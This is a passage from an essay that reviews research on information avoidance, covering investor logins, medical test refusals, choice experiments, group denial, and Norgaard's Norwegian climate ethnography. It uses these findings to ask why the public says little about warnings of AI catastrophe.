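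In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) studied 617 British clients of Barclays Wealth Management from 2004 to 2009. They found that investors logged in to their accounts more often even after ordinary daily market falls, and named the behaviour after meerkats, which watch for danger. The table converts their model coefficients into percentage changes in logins.

| Logins counted | Market up 1% | Market down 1% |
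|---|---|---|
| All trading days | 5.9% more | 2.2% more |
| Only days on which the client did not trade | 5.5% more | 0.4% more |
| Only days on which the client did not trade, with returns averaged over five days | 5.6% more | 1.8% fewer |
| Weekends, after Friday's market movement | 1.9% more | 3.1% more |

When Gherzi and colleagues left out the days on which clients traded, the response to a daily fall almost vanished, and over five days it became a mild ostrich effect. This suggests that many clients who logged in after a fall did so to trade. But logins after a fall were more likely to end in a trade, so leaving out trading days makes the comparison uneven by removing a larger share of the logins that followed falls.

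The weekend result is harder to explain this way. Clients could only place orders for Monday, yet more of them checked their accounts after a bad Friday. They were also more likely to check on both Saturday and Sunday, which directly contradicts the Vanguard result. When Gherzi and colleagues used the whole week's return instead of Friday's, they detected no effect of a falling market.

The Barclays and Vanguard investors were very different. Barclays invited only clients who traded more than once a year. About 3% of them completed the survey, and 93% of those respondents were men. They logged in on 37% of trading days, far more often than the typical Vanguard customer. Gherzi and colleagues also compared logins on trading days with the market's movement that day, while Sicherman and colleagues used the previous day's movement. People who trade often have good reason to log in while the market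 is falling. The Vanguard customers are probably a better guide to how the general public behaves.

Clients in the Barclays study also rated their own neuroticism on four statements, covering traits such as fearing the worst and getting stressed easily. The more neurotic clients logged in less at weekends whatever the market had done, but on trading days they increased their logins more steeply after a fall than calmer clients did. Anxious people may therefore be drawn to bad news when it arrives. Anyone who attributes silence about AI to fear has to explain why fear would make people look away in this case.

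Gherzi and colleagues' findings do not hold for everyday banking. *The Ostrich in Us* analyses the bank records and logins of people in Iceland who used an app that displayed their accounts but did not let them move money. They logged in more when they had more cash and when their pay arrived. They logged in less as soon as their balance fell below zero, and less still as the overdraft grew. A lack of practical use does not explain this well, because someone running up an overdraft has more reason to check the balance than someone with money to spare. But people who were overdrawn may have known roughly what they would see.

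### Refusing a medical result

A medical test result can be both more frightening and more useful than a bank balance. Golman and colleagues describe a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never returned for the result. They had good reason to return, since treatment prolongs life and makes people less likely to infect others.

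The 18% who stayed away may not all have been avoiding information. Only 23% of them, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had stayed away because they were afraid. The rest may have been busy or found the trip too much trouble. The true share could be higher than 4%, because people can blame an inconvenience for a decision they really made out of fear. Golman and colleagues point out that people may use the cost of a medical test as an excuse even to themselves.

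Golman and colleagues report a study in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two types of herpes virus and made anyone who refused a result give up $10. Five per cent gave up the money to avoid their HSV-1 result, and 16% to avoid their result for HSV-2, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious. Everyone who refused the HSV-1 result also refused the HSV-2 result. Both infections are incurable, so a difference in treatment can't explain why about three times as many people refused the HSV-2 result, but dread of a worse diagnosis can. This fits Kőszegi's prediction that fear keeps patients away mainly in serious cases.

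Yaniv, Benador and Sagi found that people are also more willing to take a test when a treatment exists, so we expect people to avoid testing most when a disease is both very serious and incurable.

A 2013 study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, cited by Golman and colleagues, found that few people at risk of Huntington's disease took the test for it. Two-thirds of the people Nancy Wexler had asked said they would take it, which is a good reason to distrust what people say they would want to know. Oster and colleagues also found that untested people made plans, such as when to retire, much as they would if they did not have the mutation. Dread alone doesn't explain this, because someone who only dreaded the answer would still plan for a 50% chance of falling ill. The plans make more sense if untested people have let themselves believe that they will be fine, as Brunnermeier and Parker's theory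 of hopeful beliefs would predict.

Even when a medical test is free, people may refuse it for reasons other than not wanting to know the result. If a bad result could make insurance more expensive or harder to get, declining the test may be a sensible financial decision.

### The missing motive

A login record looks the same whether the customer stayed away out of dread or was just busy, so one person's failure to look is almost no evidence of motive. Researchers can infer a motive only from comparisons, such as between customers with and without shares, or between the two herpes results.

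These comparisons can show that bad news keeps people away, but they are less good at showing why. Sicherman and colleagues mention that an investor might want to stay optimistic, to keep thinking of herself as a good investor, or just to avoid something unpleasant, all of which would produce the same pattern of logins. The distinction matters for AI because a message that gives grounds for hope might work on someone who looks away to protect her optimism, but would do little for someone protecting her opinion of her own judgement.

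The records give some evidence about whether people who don't look also don't act. Sicherman and colleagues found that customers who checked their accounts less after market falls also tended to trade less in falling markets. This may have helped them, since small investors often sell after a fall and miss the recovery. Avoidance can therefore reduce action without always leaving people worse off.

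### How far this applies to AI warnings

Nancy Wexler could avoid her test result for decades because only a laboratory could give it to her. AI warnings are already public, so people who follow the news can't avoid hearing them. Someone who has heard Geoffrey Hinton on the radio can avoid only further details, or thinking about what he said. The closest parallel is the Vanguard customers who were choosing whether to dwell on prices they already knew. They were more inclined to check the same prices twice in a weekend after the market rose than after it fell.

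Publicity can also overcome avoidance. Vanguard customers checked their accounts more when the stock market was on the front page, and many checked in late 2008, when the news was certain to be bad. The online panic about AI in September 2026 could be a similar case.

A genetic test for Huntington's moves a person from a 50% risk to near certainty one way or the other. An article about AI adds one more opinion to a dispute among experts and is unlikely to change a reader's estimate by much, so she has less to fear from it. But uncertainty may itself lead people to avoid information, as Caplin and Leahy's approach allows. Sicherman and colleagues found that a ten-point rise in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to fluctuate, was associated with 4% fewer logins. The gap that Galai and Sade found in Israel also widened in uncertain times.

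AI catastrophe would affect everyone, but people who dismiss the warnings have no bad news to dread, like the Vanguard customers without shares. People who believe the warnings can do less with the information than a patient with HIV, who can start treatment, or an investor, who can sell her shares without anyone else's agreement. Avoidance could therefore be more common with AI than with pensions, but so could lack of interest.

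Effects this small make it hard to blame avoidance for most of the public's silence. A falling market reduced logins by about a tenth, and 84% of Ganguly and Tasoff's participants would not give up $10 to avoid even the more threatening herpes result. Those participants also had to decide because they were offered the result. Most people never have to decide whether to learn about AI, so they are more like the 499 in 500 Swedish savers who did not look at their pensions on an average day. If avoidance works the same way with AI, it makes people who already follow the subject follow it a little less, and explains very little about people who have never taken an interest.

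People at risk of Huntington's disease usually refuse the test for it, and campaigners could argue that extinction is more like Huntington's than like a bad week on the stock market. The comparison is fair as to how serious the threat is, but many of the people who refuse the test have watched a parent die of the disease and know exactly what they are refusing to find out. Few people have thought about AI catastrophe long enough, or believe in it firmly enough, to avoid information about it in that way.

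## Choice experiments: when people decline to learn

A Vanguard customer who doesn't check her account may dread the balance, or she may be on holiday. A choice experiment rules out the second explanation. Researchers ask each participant whether she wants a piece of free information, so nobody can miss it by accident.

Researchers usually also change one thing at random, such as whether participants first hear how to protect themselves. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a clear difference in how many refuse can be attributed to that change. Researchers still can't tell from a single refusal why someone refused, since some participants are bored or want to finish and get paid, so they again compare groups or compare the same person's responses to two offers.

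### A questionnaire about not wanting to know

In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020) developed a 13-item questionnaire about information that could be unpleasant but useful. Eleven items describe a situation. In one, a doctor can use your answers from a check-up to estimate how long you will live. In another, you have kept your retirement savings in one fund for ten years and can find out how much you would have if you had chosen a different one. In a third, you overhear wedding guests discussing the toast you gave. People answer on a four-point scale from "definitely don't want to know" to "definitely want to know". The other two items ask about painful information in general.

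In the first study, 380 people recruited online leaned towards not knowing in 32% of their answers. 21% would rather not learn whether they had a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, while 51% would rather not know how the other retirement fund had done. In pilot versions that told people whether to expect good or bad news, they generally said they were less interested when they expected bad news, which is the ostrich effect as measured by self-report.

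People's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between two tests four weeks apart. The scores had no detectable relationship with gender, age, education, income or politics. Neurotic people were slightly more inclined to avoid information, and people with more confidence in their own abilities were slightly less so. The result for neurotic people fits poorly with the finding that neurotic Barclays clients checked their accounts more when the market fell.

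Nancy Wexler's survey of Huntington's families gives reason to distrust answers like these, so Ho and colleagues also offered people real information. In their largest study, 1,459 people took part in two rounds two weeks apart. In each round they could choose to visit a website with potentially unwelcome information, and in one round they also filled in the questionnaire. The table leaves out the offers about politics. Its second column averages the answers to the hypothetical questions on each subject.

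| Subject | Would rather not know, in hypothetical questions | Real offer | Declined in first round | Declined in second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 26% | Own risk of burnout | 74% | 50% |
| Money | 33% | Estimate of own retirement income | 77% | 56% |
| Personal traits | 33% | An algorithm's verdict on own photograph | 87% | 71% |
| Work | 26% | Pay of men and women by occupation | 70% | 49% |
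| Environment | Not asked | Local effects of climate change | 65% | 37% |

The questionnaire predicted who would accept an offer, though not who would want the retirement estimate. Among people who filled it in first, each extra point on its four-point scale multiplied the odds of accepting an offer two weeks later by 1.78, which would raise an even chance to 64%. But a whole point is a large difference, since most people score within about 0.6 of the average. An older questionnaire of general statements, such as "I would rather not know how others perceive me", did not predict the choices at all.

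The questionnaire is a much worse guide to how many people will refuse. Real refusals were far more common than hypothetical ones, probably mainly for reasons other than dread. Uploading a photograph to an unknown algorithm raises worries about privacy. Visiting any website takes time, and these participants were earning between 20 cents and $2 for a survey. Refusals also fell by 16 to 28 percentage points between the rounds, although the offers were the same. Fear of a small pension is unlikely to fade that much in two weeks, so many people who refused in the first round may just have been in a hurry.

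### A list of ways to protect yourself

If Witte's model is right, telling people what they can do about a danger should make some of those who avoid bad news willing to hear it. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action*, tested this on 2,031 people in India, using information about how many years of life they lose to air pollution. The detailed results here come from Balietti and colleagues' 2023 working paper.

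Participants first read about the sources of air pollution and the illnesses and roughly 1.7 million premature deaths it causes in India each year. They rated the air in their home district from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A randomly chosen half then read a list of ways to protect themselves, including face masks, air purifiers and better ventilation. They had to summarise the list and answer a question about it correctly before continuing. The other half read nothing in place of the list.

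Everyone then chose whether to see how much life expectancy people in their district lose to pollution on average. The loss ranged from about 1 to 12 years and averaged almost 6. Participants knew that the researchers would follow their choice with a probability of only 60%, so some people who had refused the number saw it anyway. This let Balietti and colleagues study memory both among those who wanted the number and among those who didn't.

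After two minutes of counting coins in pictures, participants who had seen the number tried to recall it. They earned 40 rupees, about 50 US cents, for an exact answer and half that for an answer within half a year of the correct one. The researchers counted both kinds of answer as successful recall. They later ran almost the same experiment with 2,264 people in the United States.

| | Without the list | With the list |
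|---|---|---|
| India: preferred not to see the number | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| India: saw the number but did not recall it | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| United States: preferred not to see the number | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| United States: saw the number but did not recall it | 16.7% | 15.3% |

The list did not reduce avoidance in either country. In India, the share who refused was 0.3 percentage points higher with the list (the text of the working paper mistakenly says lower), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.81). The estimate makes a reduction of much more than two points unlikely, but so few people refused without the list that it could not have reduced refusals by much.

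Recall in India was clearly better among people who read the list (p = 0.007). Failure to recall the number is harder to interpret than refusal to see it, because a person may never have read the number properly, and Balietti and colleagues make no claim about which process was at work. Among people who did not read the list, those who had asked not to see the number were about 20 percentage points less likely to remember it than those who had wanted to see it. This suggests that avoiding the number and failing to recall it share a cause, but that cause could as easily be lack of interest as dread. The comprehension exercise might also have made people who read the list more attentive, but they did no better at counting coins.

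### The optimists

About 18% of the Indian participants rated their local air 1 or 2, although the loss of life in their districts was about the same as in districts that other people rated 3 to 6. Among these optimists, the list raised the share who wanted the number by 6 percentage points (p = 0.024). It also raised recall by about 14 percentage points, from 45%.

The effect on recall is more believable than the effect on avoidance. It appeared again in the United States, where the list improved the most optimistic group's recall by almost 18 points. The effect on avoidance did not reappear there. American optimists accepted the number about 5 points less often with the list, a difference that chance could explain. Balietti and colleagues had also divided the Indian sample into five groups by their ratings, so even if the list did nothing, there would still be about an 11% chance that at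 least one of them would show a result as strong as the Indian optimists'.

Their model, in which people enjoy believing that the harm is milder than the evidence suggests, also fits the refusals less well than it first appears to. Let Z be the harm, γ how effective a person thinks protection is, and C how costly it is. Someone will refuse the information if she believes in a harm smaller than

(E[Z] − kE[Z²]) / (1 − kE[Z]), where k = γ²/2C.

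Suppose pollution shortens the lives of people in a district by either 2 or 8 years, with equal probability, so that the average loss is 5 years. If protection is useless, γ is 0 and the cut-off is 5, so everyone who lets herself believe in a below-average loss refuses the information. With γ = 1 and C = 10, the cut-off falls to 4.4. News of effective protection would then persuade people who believe in a loss of between 4.4 and 5 years to accept the information, but those who believe in a smaller loss would still refuse it.

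In India, the list changed the choices of the most hopeful people rather than those of the mildly hopeful. Without the list, optimists refused no more often than pessimists, although in the model pessimists never refuse. The model may still describe some people, but the pattern of refusals is weak evidence for it.

The American results add another difficulty, because twice as many people declined to see the number even though the average loss was only half a year. In Kőszegi's theory, fear makes people avoid information mainly in serious cases, so we would expect the reverse. The comparison is loose because the samples came from different survey companies, but a likely reason is that people are not very interested in a loss of half a year. If so, a good part of the avoidance measured in the experiment is indifference.

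*The Comfort of Not Knowing*, a University of Zurich summary for the general public, concludes that people are more willing to face difficult information if they believe they can make a difference, and advises policymakers to pair bad news with ways of coping. In the samples as a whole, the evidence supports an effect of this belief on remembering the information, but not on choosing to receive it. In the abstract of the journal article, Balietti and colleagues claim only the improvement in recall.

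### Not wanting to know who gets hurt

People also avoid learning what their choices do to others. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment now known as the moral wiggle room task. As Big Think describes it, a participant chooses between $5 and $6 for herself, and her choice also determines how much another person gets. She doesn't know whether taking the extra dollar would leave the other person worse off, but she can find out for free before she decides.

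Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined the results of experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% of participants chose not to learn the consequences of their decisions. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when experimenters told them the consequences. Some of those who didn't look may not have cared, but Vu and colleagues found evidence that others were seeking an excuse. People who don't know they are hurting anyone can take the larger payment and still think of themselves as fair.

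Bad news would only make it harder for the participant to take the extra dollar with a clear conscience, so this avoidance has little to do with dread. *Inconvenient Truths*, an experiment on a similar task, found that people were more likely to stay ignorant when the fair option would cost them more, and that how much the other person stood to gain made little difference.

People who profit from AI could have the same motive. An engineer at an AI company who looked closely at the arguments about extinction might feel obliged to give up a large salary, and an investor might feel obliged to sell. If the result in *Inconvenient Truths* applies to them, their willingness to look would depend much more on how much money they stand to lose than on how many lives are at stake.

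Users have less to lose, but people also avoid information that might spoil small pleasures. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2016) reports an experiment in which 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk from overeating consumed significantly more as a result. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write her reports may likewise prefer not to read about the company that makes it.

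There are two reasons to doubt that this explains much of the public's silence. First, a participant's choice in the laboratory determines what happens to the other person, but one chatbot subscription hardly affects what an AI company builds. A user who has read every warning can tell herself that cancelling would change nothing, so she doesn't need ignorance as an excuse. Second, the motive to stay ignorant should be stronger among AI researchers and executives, but some of them know the warnings very well, and a few, like Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, have issued them.

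Where moral convenience does matter, a frightening warning or a plan of action may be the wrong remedy. Someone who avoids learning about harm because she would have to give something up needs a way to do the right thing that requires less sacrifice, such as a similar job outside the industry. In a post for psychologists, Vu also suggests that strong moral language threatens people's view of themselves and so encourages wilful ignorance, though she says the idea still needs systematic testing. If she is right, accusing AI staff of gambling with people's lives could make some of them less willing to listen.

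### How children start to look away

The University of Chicago's *Origins of the 'Ostrich Effect'* describes a 2025 study in which Radhika Santhanagopalan and her colleagues looked for the age at which children start to avoid information. They offered children information that might upset them, challenge a belief, spoil something they liked, reflect badly on them or get in the way of their own interests. Children aged 5 and 6 still wanted to know, but those aged 7 to 10 were much more likely to decline.

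One of the tests addresses the possibility that children declined information because it bored them. Each child thought of a favourite and a least favourite sweet, and the researchers offered a video about why eating each one was bad for their teeth. Older children didn't want to learn this about their favourite but were happy to learn it about their least favourite, whereas children bored by dental videos would have declined both.

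The researchers also gave children a version of the moral wiggle room task. The children could see that one bucket held more stickers for them than the other, but the number for their partner was hidden. Older children were more likely to choose not to find out that number, although they would have lost nothing by asking.

Children of every age were willing to learn that they had done badly on a test. Santhanagopalan thinks this may be because schools tell them they can improve if they work at it, which would make the bad news useful. This is the same idea as the list of protective measures, but here it is a guess made after seeing the results. The experiment did not vary what children believed about their ability to improve.

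### When other people avoid it too

In the experiments described so far, each person decided alone, but the response to a shared danger depends on what many people do. In Bénabou's model of denial in groups, each person in denial makes the outcome worse for the others, which gives them more to dread from learning the truth. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo tested this in *Heads in the Sand* (2025), using a threat that participants would actually experience.

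In one experiment, researchers put participants in groups and told them that everyone in the group might have to listen to a series of distressing screams at the end of the session. Each person could find out immediately whether the screams were coming or wait and see. Finding out carried no penalty, and the more members chose to do it, the quieter any screams would be for the whole group.

Before the choice, Sonderegger and colleagues told some groups that 80% of people in an earlier group had avoided the information, and told others that 20% had. Participants who heard the higher figure expected 59% of their own group to avoid it, while those who heard the lower figure expected 37%. Those who heard the higher figure also avoided it more often themselves (33% versus 24%).

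People may simply copy one another, which would give the same result. To check, the researchers asked participants how they expected to feel after good news and after bad news. Those who thought many others were avoiding the information expected to feel worse after bad news, but no different after good news. Copying would not explain this difference. In Bénabou's account, bad news should be harder to face when many others avoid the information, because the screams would be louder.

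People differed widely around this average. The researchers also asked each participant what she would do for every possible share of avoiders in her group. About 42% would always find out and just under 9% never would. Another 40% said that it depended on the others. Half of these would avoid the information if others did, while the other half would become more willing to find out, which limits how far ignorance can spread.

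Sonderegger and colleagues simulated groups in which some people always avoid the information and everyone else follows the others. When the share of committed avoiders rose from 10% to 20%, the typical share of the group that ended up ignorant rose from 22% to 100%. But no group in the experiment looked much like this, since the most common type of participant always wanted to know.

This result may apply to AI better than the others do. Participants had a reason to ask because they could influence the screams, whereas a citizen has almost no influence over AI. But the spread of ignorance depends on what everyone else does, and a danger the public ignores is more alarming than one governments are under pressure to deal with. Campaigners who complain that nobody is paying attention may therefore make the subject harder to face for some of the people they want to reach. Telling people how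 many others are worried might work better, although the experiment suggests that a similar number would respond in the opposite way.

### Offering people a warning about AI

No published experiment appears to have offered people information about AI catastrophe and recorded who turned it down. Researchers studying AI's threat to jobs have mostly shown people the information without asking whether they wanted it, as in the surveys by Lergetporer and colleagues and in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

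The closest evidence comes from a hypothetical question that Ho and colleagues included in an additional set of items about work. They told respondents that AI is likely to cause job losses in many occupations, then asked whether they would want to know if their own job is at risk from automation in the next ten years. Only about one in seven would rather not know, the lowest share for any of the 18 items in that study. People are evidently willing to hear about some threats from AI. But a worker who learns that her job is at risk can retrain or look for another, while someone who learns that humanity may die out has no equivalent option.

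None of these experiments gives a refusal rate that can be applied to AI. Sonderegger and colleagues note that rates in the published research run from 5% to more than 90%. Participants are also asked directly whether they want the information, and most people are never asked that about AI. In India, 92% of people agreed to see how much life they were losing to pollution, but that doesn't mean 92% would open an article about it.

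The lack of a simple protective action could raise or lower the rate of avoidance for AI. In Balietti and colleagues' model, it makes avoidance as common as it can be. But the experiment gives little reason to think that offering people a plan would reduce avoidance. The list of protective measures increased people's sense of control more than twice as much in the United States as in India, and still did not reduce the number who refused to hear about pollution. If learning that a mask would help does not make people more willing to hear about pollution, a politician's address is unlikely to make them more willing to hear about AI.

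A plan might do more for people who have already heard the warning. The list's clearest benefit was to memory, and most people who follow the news have probably come across the claim that AI could kill everyone, but they may not keep it in mind. But Balietti and colleagues measured recall after only a few minutes. They invited participants back two weeks later, but who returned depended on what had happened in the first session, so the follow-up could not show whether the benefit lasted.

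Another possibility is to offer a different kind of information. The University of Michigan paper *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* describes an experiment in which some people who refused a perfectly accurate forecast were willing to accept "positively skewed" information, which carries a small chance of very good news and a large chance of slightly bad news. Such information can raise a person's hopes a lot but lower them only slightly. The finding goes against Kőszegi's result that an anxious patient wants either the best doctor or none. It also means that someone who won't read a thorough assessment of AI's dangers might still read about a promising attempt to make AI safe, even if she suspects it will probably fail.

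The experiment with sweets suggests how a test with articles about AI could account for boredom. Researchers would offer each participant two articles of the same length, one on human extinction and one on a less troubling AI topic, such as how companies build data centres. People who find AI boring would decline both. Those who declined only the article on extinction might do so out of dread or disbelief, and researchers would still need each person's own estimate of the risk to tell which.

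## Interviews and ethnography: how people change the subject

Unlike a choice experiment, a conversation rarely includes a clear offer of information. Someone mentions a danger at dinner, the others take it up or let it drop, and nobody feels they have made a decision. Sociologists study this by listening to what people talk about and noting what they leave out.

In the fullest study of this kind, *Living in Denial* (2011), Kari Norgaard describes a Norwegian town whose residents accepted the facts about global warming but rarely discussed them.

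### A winter without snow

Norgaard, an American sociologist, spent a year in Bygdaby, her pseudonym for a rural community of about 14,000 people in western Norway. She explains in an earlier paper, *We Don't Really Want To Know* (2006), that by studying Norwegians she could set aside several simpler reasons for silence about the climate. Americans who say nothing might not know the facts, might doubt them, or might be too poor or too bored by politics to respond. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, and they tied with the Japanese for the highest newspaper readership in the world.

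From June 2000 to May 2001 she attended local meetings, read the papers and watched the regional news. She interviewed 21 women and 25 men for an hour or two each. She asked what they saw as the greatest challenges facing their community, their country and the world. Global warming often didn't come up. When it didn't, she asked about the recent weather, and then whether they believed the climate was changing and whether they talked about it with friends.

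The weather that winter was hard to ignore. November was 5°C warmer than the 30-year average, and the snow came about two months late. The ski area didn't open until 26 December, with a single run of artificial snow, so about three dozen employees started their winter jobs late. A woman drowned when the ice on the local lake cracked under her. Norgaard counted 34 stories about climate change in Norway's three largest newspapers between November and January.

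When people in Bygdaby shook their heads over the weather, they mentioned climate change. Norgaard met one man who said he wasn't concerned and a couple who raised doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue. Yet the local newspaper did not discuss global warming, and neither did the political, voluntary and environmental groups whose strategy meetings she attended.

### What people preferred not to feel

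Norgaard's explanation is that thinking about the climate made people feel bad in several ways at once. In *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, she lists fear about whether their world would last, helplessness, guilt, and a threat to their sense of who they were. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, notes that each feeling was tied to something people valued: guilt to their identity, helplessness to their belief that they could achieve things, and fear of the future to their security.

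Guilt was a particular problem for Norwegians. They liked to think of themselves as simple people who lived close to nature, but their country owed much of its wealth to oil and gas, and had tripled production in ten years. Norgaard argues that silence about the climate therefore also protected Norway's economic interests.

Vigdis, a student, told Norgaard that she often got frightened, and that her fear depended on how much she thought about it. One man held his hands in front of his eyes as he said, "people want to protect themselves a bit."

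Vigdis differs from the patient who won't see a doctor, because she already knew the bad news and had little left to dread learning. She could still control how much attention she gave it. Her remark comes close to Golman and Loewenstein's theory, in which an unpleasant belief hurts more the more a person attends to it. Kjersti, a teacher at the agricultural school, described the result as living in one way and thinking in another.

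### Phrases that close a subject

Norgaard uses the British sociologist Stanley Cohen's distinction between three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people reject the facts. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them a more comfortable meaning, as when an army calls dead civilians "collateral damage". In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their meaning, but not what these imply about how they should feel or act. Norgaard thinks implicatory denial best describes Bygdaby, though interpretive denial helped to sustain it.

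People had stock phrases, such as "Norway is a little land", which implied that nothing Norwegians did would make much difference. They also compared Norway with "Amerika". Newspapers repeatedly pointed out that the United States produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gases with 4% of its population. This made Norway look innocent, although the gap in emissions per person was much smaller. People also recalled that Norway had been fairly poor until recently. The government added that selling more Norwegian gas and oil would help the climate, because the gas was cleaner than coal and producing the oil caused less pollution than producing other countries' oil.

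Some of this was true, since a country of a few million people can't do much about the climate alone. Norgaard still counts such phrases as denial because they let people acknowledge the problem without feeling responsible for it.

Unspoken habits also kept climate change out of conversation. People in Bygdaby valued optimism and staying "cool", so admitting to fear was awkward. They also paid most attention to local events and to the past. Talking about the town as it was 200 years ago was more normal than wondering what it would be like in 20 years. Events in northern Norway felt close, but events in Rome, about as far away, did not. Thinking about climate change meant thinking about distant places and the future, which people seldom did.

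A Bygdaby resident called Soren described a local version of the ostrich to Norgaard while talking about an old campaign badge against joining the European Union, not about the climate. He said that Norwegians pull their traditional hat, the *nisselue*, down over their shoulders so that they needn't worry about what happens abroad.

### Was it avoidance?

Soren's remark suggests another explanation, that people who take little interest in anything beyond their own borders will neglect most distant problems, whether or not those problems frighten them. Norgaard saw people deal similarly with global poverty and human rights, but those subjects also cause guilt, so they don't help separate the two explanations. A better comparison would be a distant subject that nobody feels bad about. If people in Bygdaby had happily discussed space exploration but not melting ice caps, parochialism could not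 have been the whole reason.

The excuses are the best evidence of avoidance. Someone who doesn't care about climate change has no need to explain why it isn't Norway's fault. But Norgaard asked her interviewees what responsibility Norwegians had, which invites people to defend themselves, so the excuses people offered one another unprompted are stronger evidence than those they offered her.

Norgaard acknowledges that she can't prove denial caused the silence, because people rarely notice the moment they turn away. Her fieldwork can show which feelings people avoid and what they say to get past them, but not how common avoidance is. She chose her interviewees partly for their knowledge of local affairs, including environmental politics, and for their ability to express their views, so they may have been more concerned than their neighbours. Andy Skuce (2013), in *Living in Denial in Norway*,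 also points out that one small town isn't representative of the country.

Readers can't easily check the details either. In the 2006 paper, a mother in her late thirties says that many people probably think they can't do anything about climate change anyway. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from Norgaard's book, the same words come from Ingrid, a high-school student. This may be a slip, and it doesn't affect the argument, but it would matter to anyone asking whether parents and teenagers avoid the subject for different reasons.

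National surveys cited in the 2006 paper show that the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to less than 10% in 2001, while the scientific evidence grew stronger. Worry may have fallen because people were protecting themselves or because they had got used to the news.

### Nuclear war: numb or just not thinking about it?

Norgaard took part of her account from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. He found people so shocked that they could not respond rationally to the world, and he called this "psychic numbing". Norgaard explains that he later applied the term to everyone who lives with nuclear weapons. He argued that we know we could all die at any moment but carry on as though we didn't know it, which he called the "absurdity of the double life".

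The second use of the term needs more support than the first. Surviving Hiroshima could plainly numb a person, but an American in 1982 had mostly read about it, and calling her numb assumes that she would otherwise be terrified. Some people who wanted to prevent nuclear war accepted that assumption. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that activists' frightening tactics had numbed many people, and advised activists to appeal to more positive emotions.

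In her 1986 chapter *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the American psychologist Susan Fiske looked for evidence of terror about nuclear war in more than 50 surveys and experiments, mostly American. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. When asked how they felt about nuclear war, people typically mentioned fear and worry. But most did not think about it often, and in a study of students and their parents, most families said they didn't discuss it. Although 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, most had never written a letter, given money or signed a petition.

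Fiske compares the average American to a friend of hers who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend seldom worried and got on with her life. Some people called this bravery, and others called it denial.

Fiske's explanation is less dramatic than Lifton's. Most people pay little attention to politics and do almost nothing political beyond voting, if that. They also doubted that they could prevent a nuclear war, and if they were right, it was not irrational to leave the subject alone. She concluded in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), her review for psychologists, that from this point of view the public's lack of response was "not at all surprising".

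The findings on activists support this reading. Activists disliked nuclear weapons only somewhat more than other Americans did. They differed mainly in believing that citizens could help prevent a war and in thinking about the subject frequently, which meant several minutes a day. If even activists thought about it for only minutes a day, we don't need numbness to explain why other people thought about it less.

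In November 1983 the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Fiske reports that people thought about nuclear war more afterwards, including those who hadn't watched the film but had presumably come across the publicity around it. Some people phoned antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The effect on people's thoughts faded after several weeks. This looks like ordinary attention, which rises and falls with news coverage, but the pattern doesn't rule out avoidance among the people who chose not to watch.

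Defenders of numbing could reply that surveys can't detect suppressed fear. Therapists did report deep-seated dread in some patients, but Fiske points out that patients who seek out a therapist known as a peace activist aren't typical. She thought that settling the question would take in-depth interviews combined with representative samples, which nobody had yet done. The field has advanced less since then than one might expect. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a research review that Fiske co-wrote, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 256 relevant articles published since the Cold War, but only some evidence that one-off studies were giving way to a coordinated field.

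Fiske also warned her colleagues about "false consensus", the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. A researcher who worries about nuclear war every day expects others to worry too, and when they don't seem to, she concludes that they are hiding it. AI campaigners can easily make the same mistake. When people have rarely thought about a danger, inattention is the better assumption, and a claim of denial needs evidence of discomfort, such as the excuses people made in Bygdaby.

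### Learning what not to mention

A community can avoid a subject even if most of its members feel no discomfort about it. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, whose work Norgaard draws on, argues that we learn from the people around us what deserves attention and what to ignore. Once we have learned to ignore something, its irrelevance seems natural. Tact also often requires us to pretend that we haven't noticed something. A child whose parents go quiet whenever someone mentions war may grow up never raising it, even if she was never afraid of it herself.

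The FrameWorks Institute (2016), which studies how the public thinks about social issues, offers a similar explanation for Americans' indifference to nuclear weapons. It attributes the indifference to deep assumptions that Americans share, not to accident or a passing mood. Accounts like these make the line between avoidance and inattention less clear, because the parents may be silent to avoid the subject while the child is silent only out of habit.

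Silence can also sustain itself because people misjudge what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose six of the ten people in an office are privately worried about AI. Each of the six would bring it up if she thought at least four colleagues were worried too, and five are. But because nobody has ever mentioned it, she guesses that only one or two are and says nothing, which helps mislead the other five. Nobody in this office dreads the subject. They would probably be relieved to discuss it, and one frank conversation could be enough to end the silence.

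This process differs from the one in Sonderegger and colleagues' experiment. People in the office are afraid only of looking foolish, while participants in the experiment who expected others to avoid the news also expected to feel worse if it was bad.

Pluralistic ignorance doesn't fit Bygdaby well, because residents could hear their neighbours commenting on the strange weather and so knew that other people had noticed. But they lacked an acceptable way to get beyond small talk.

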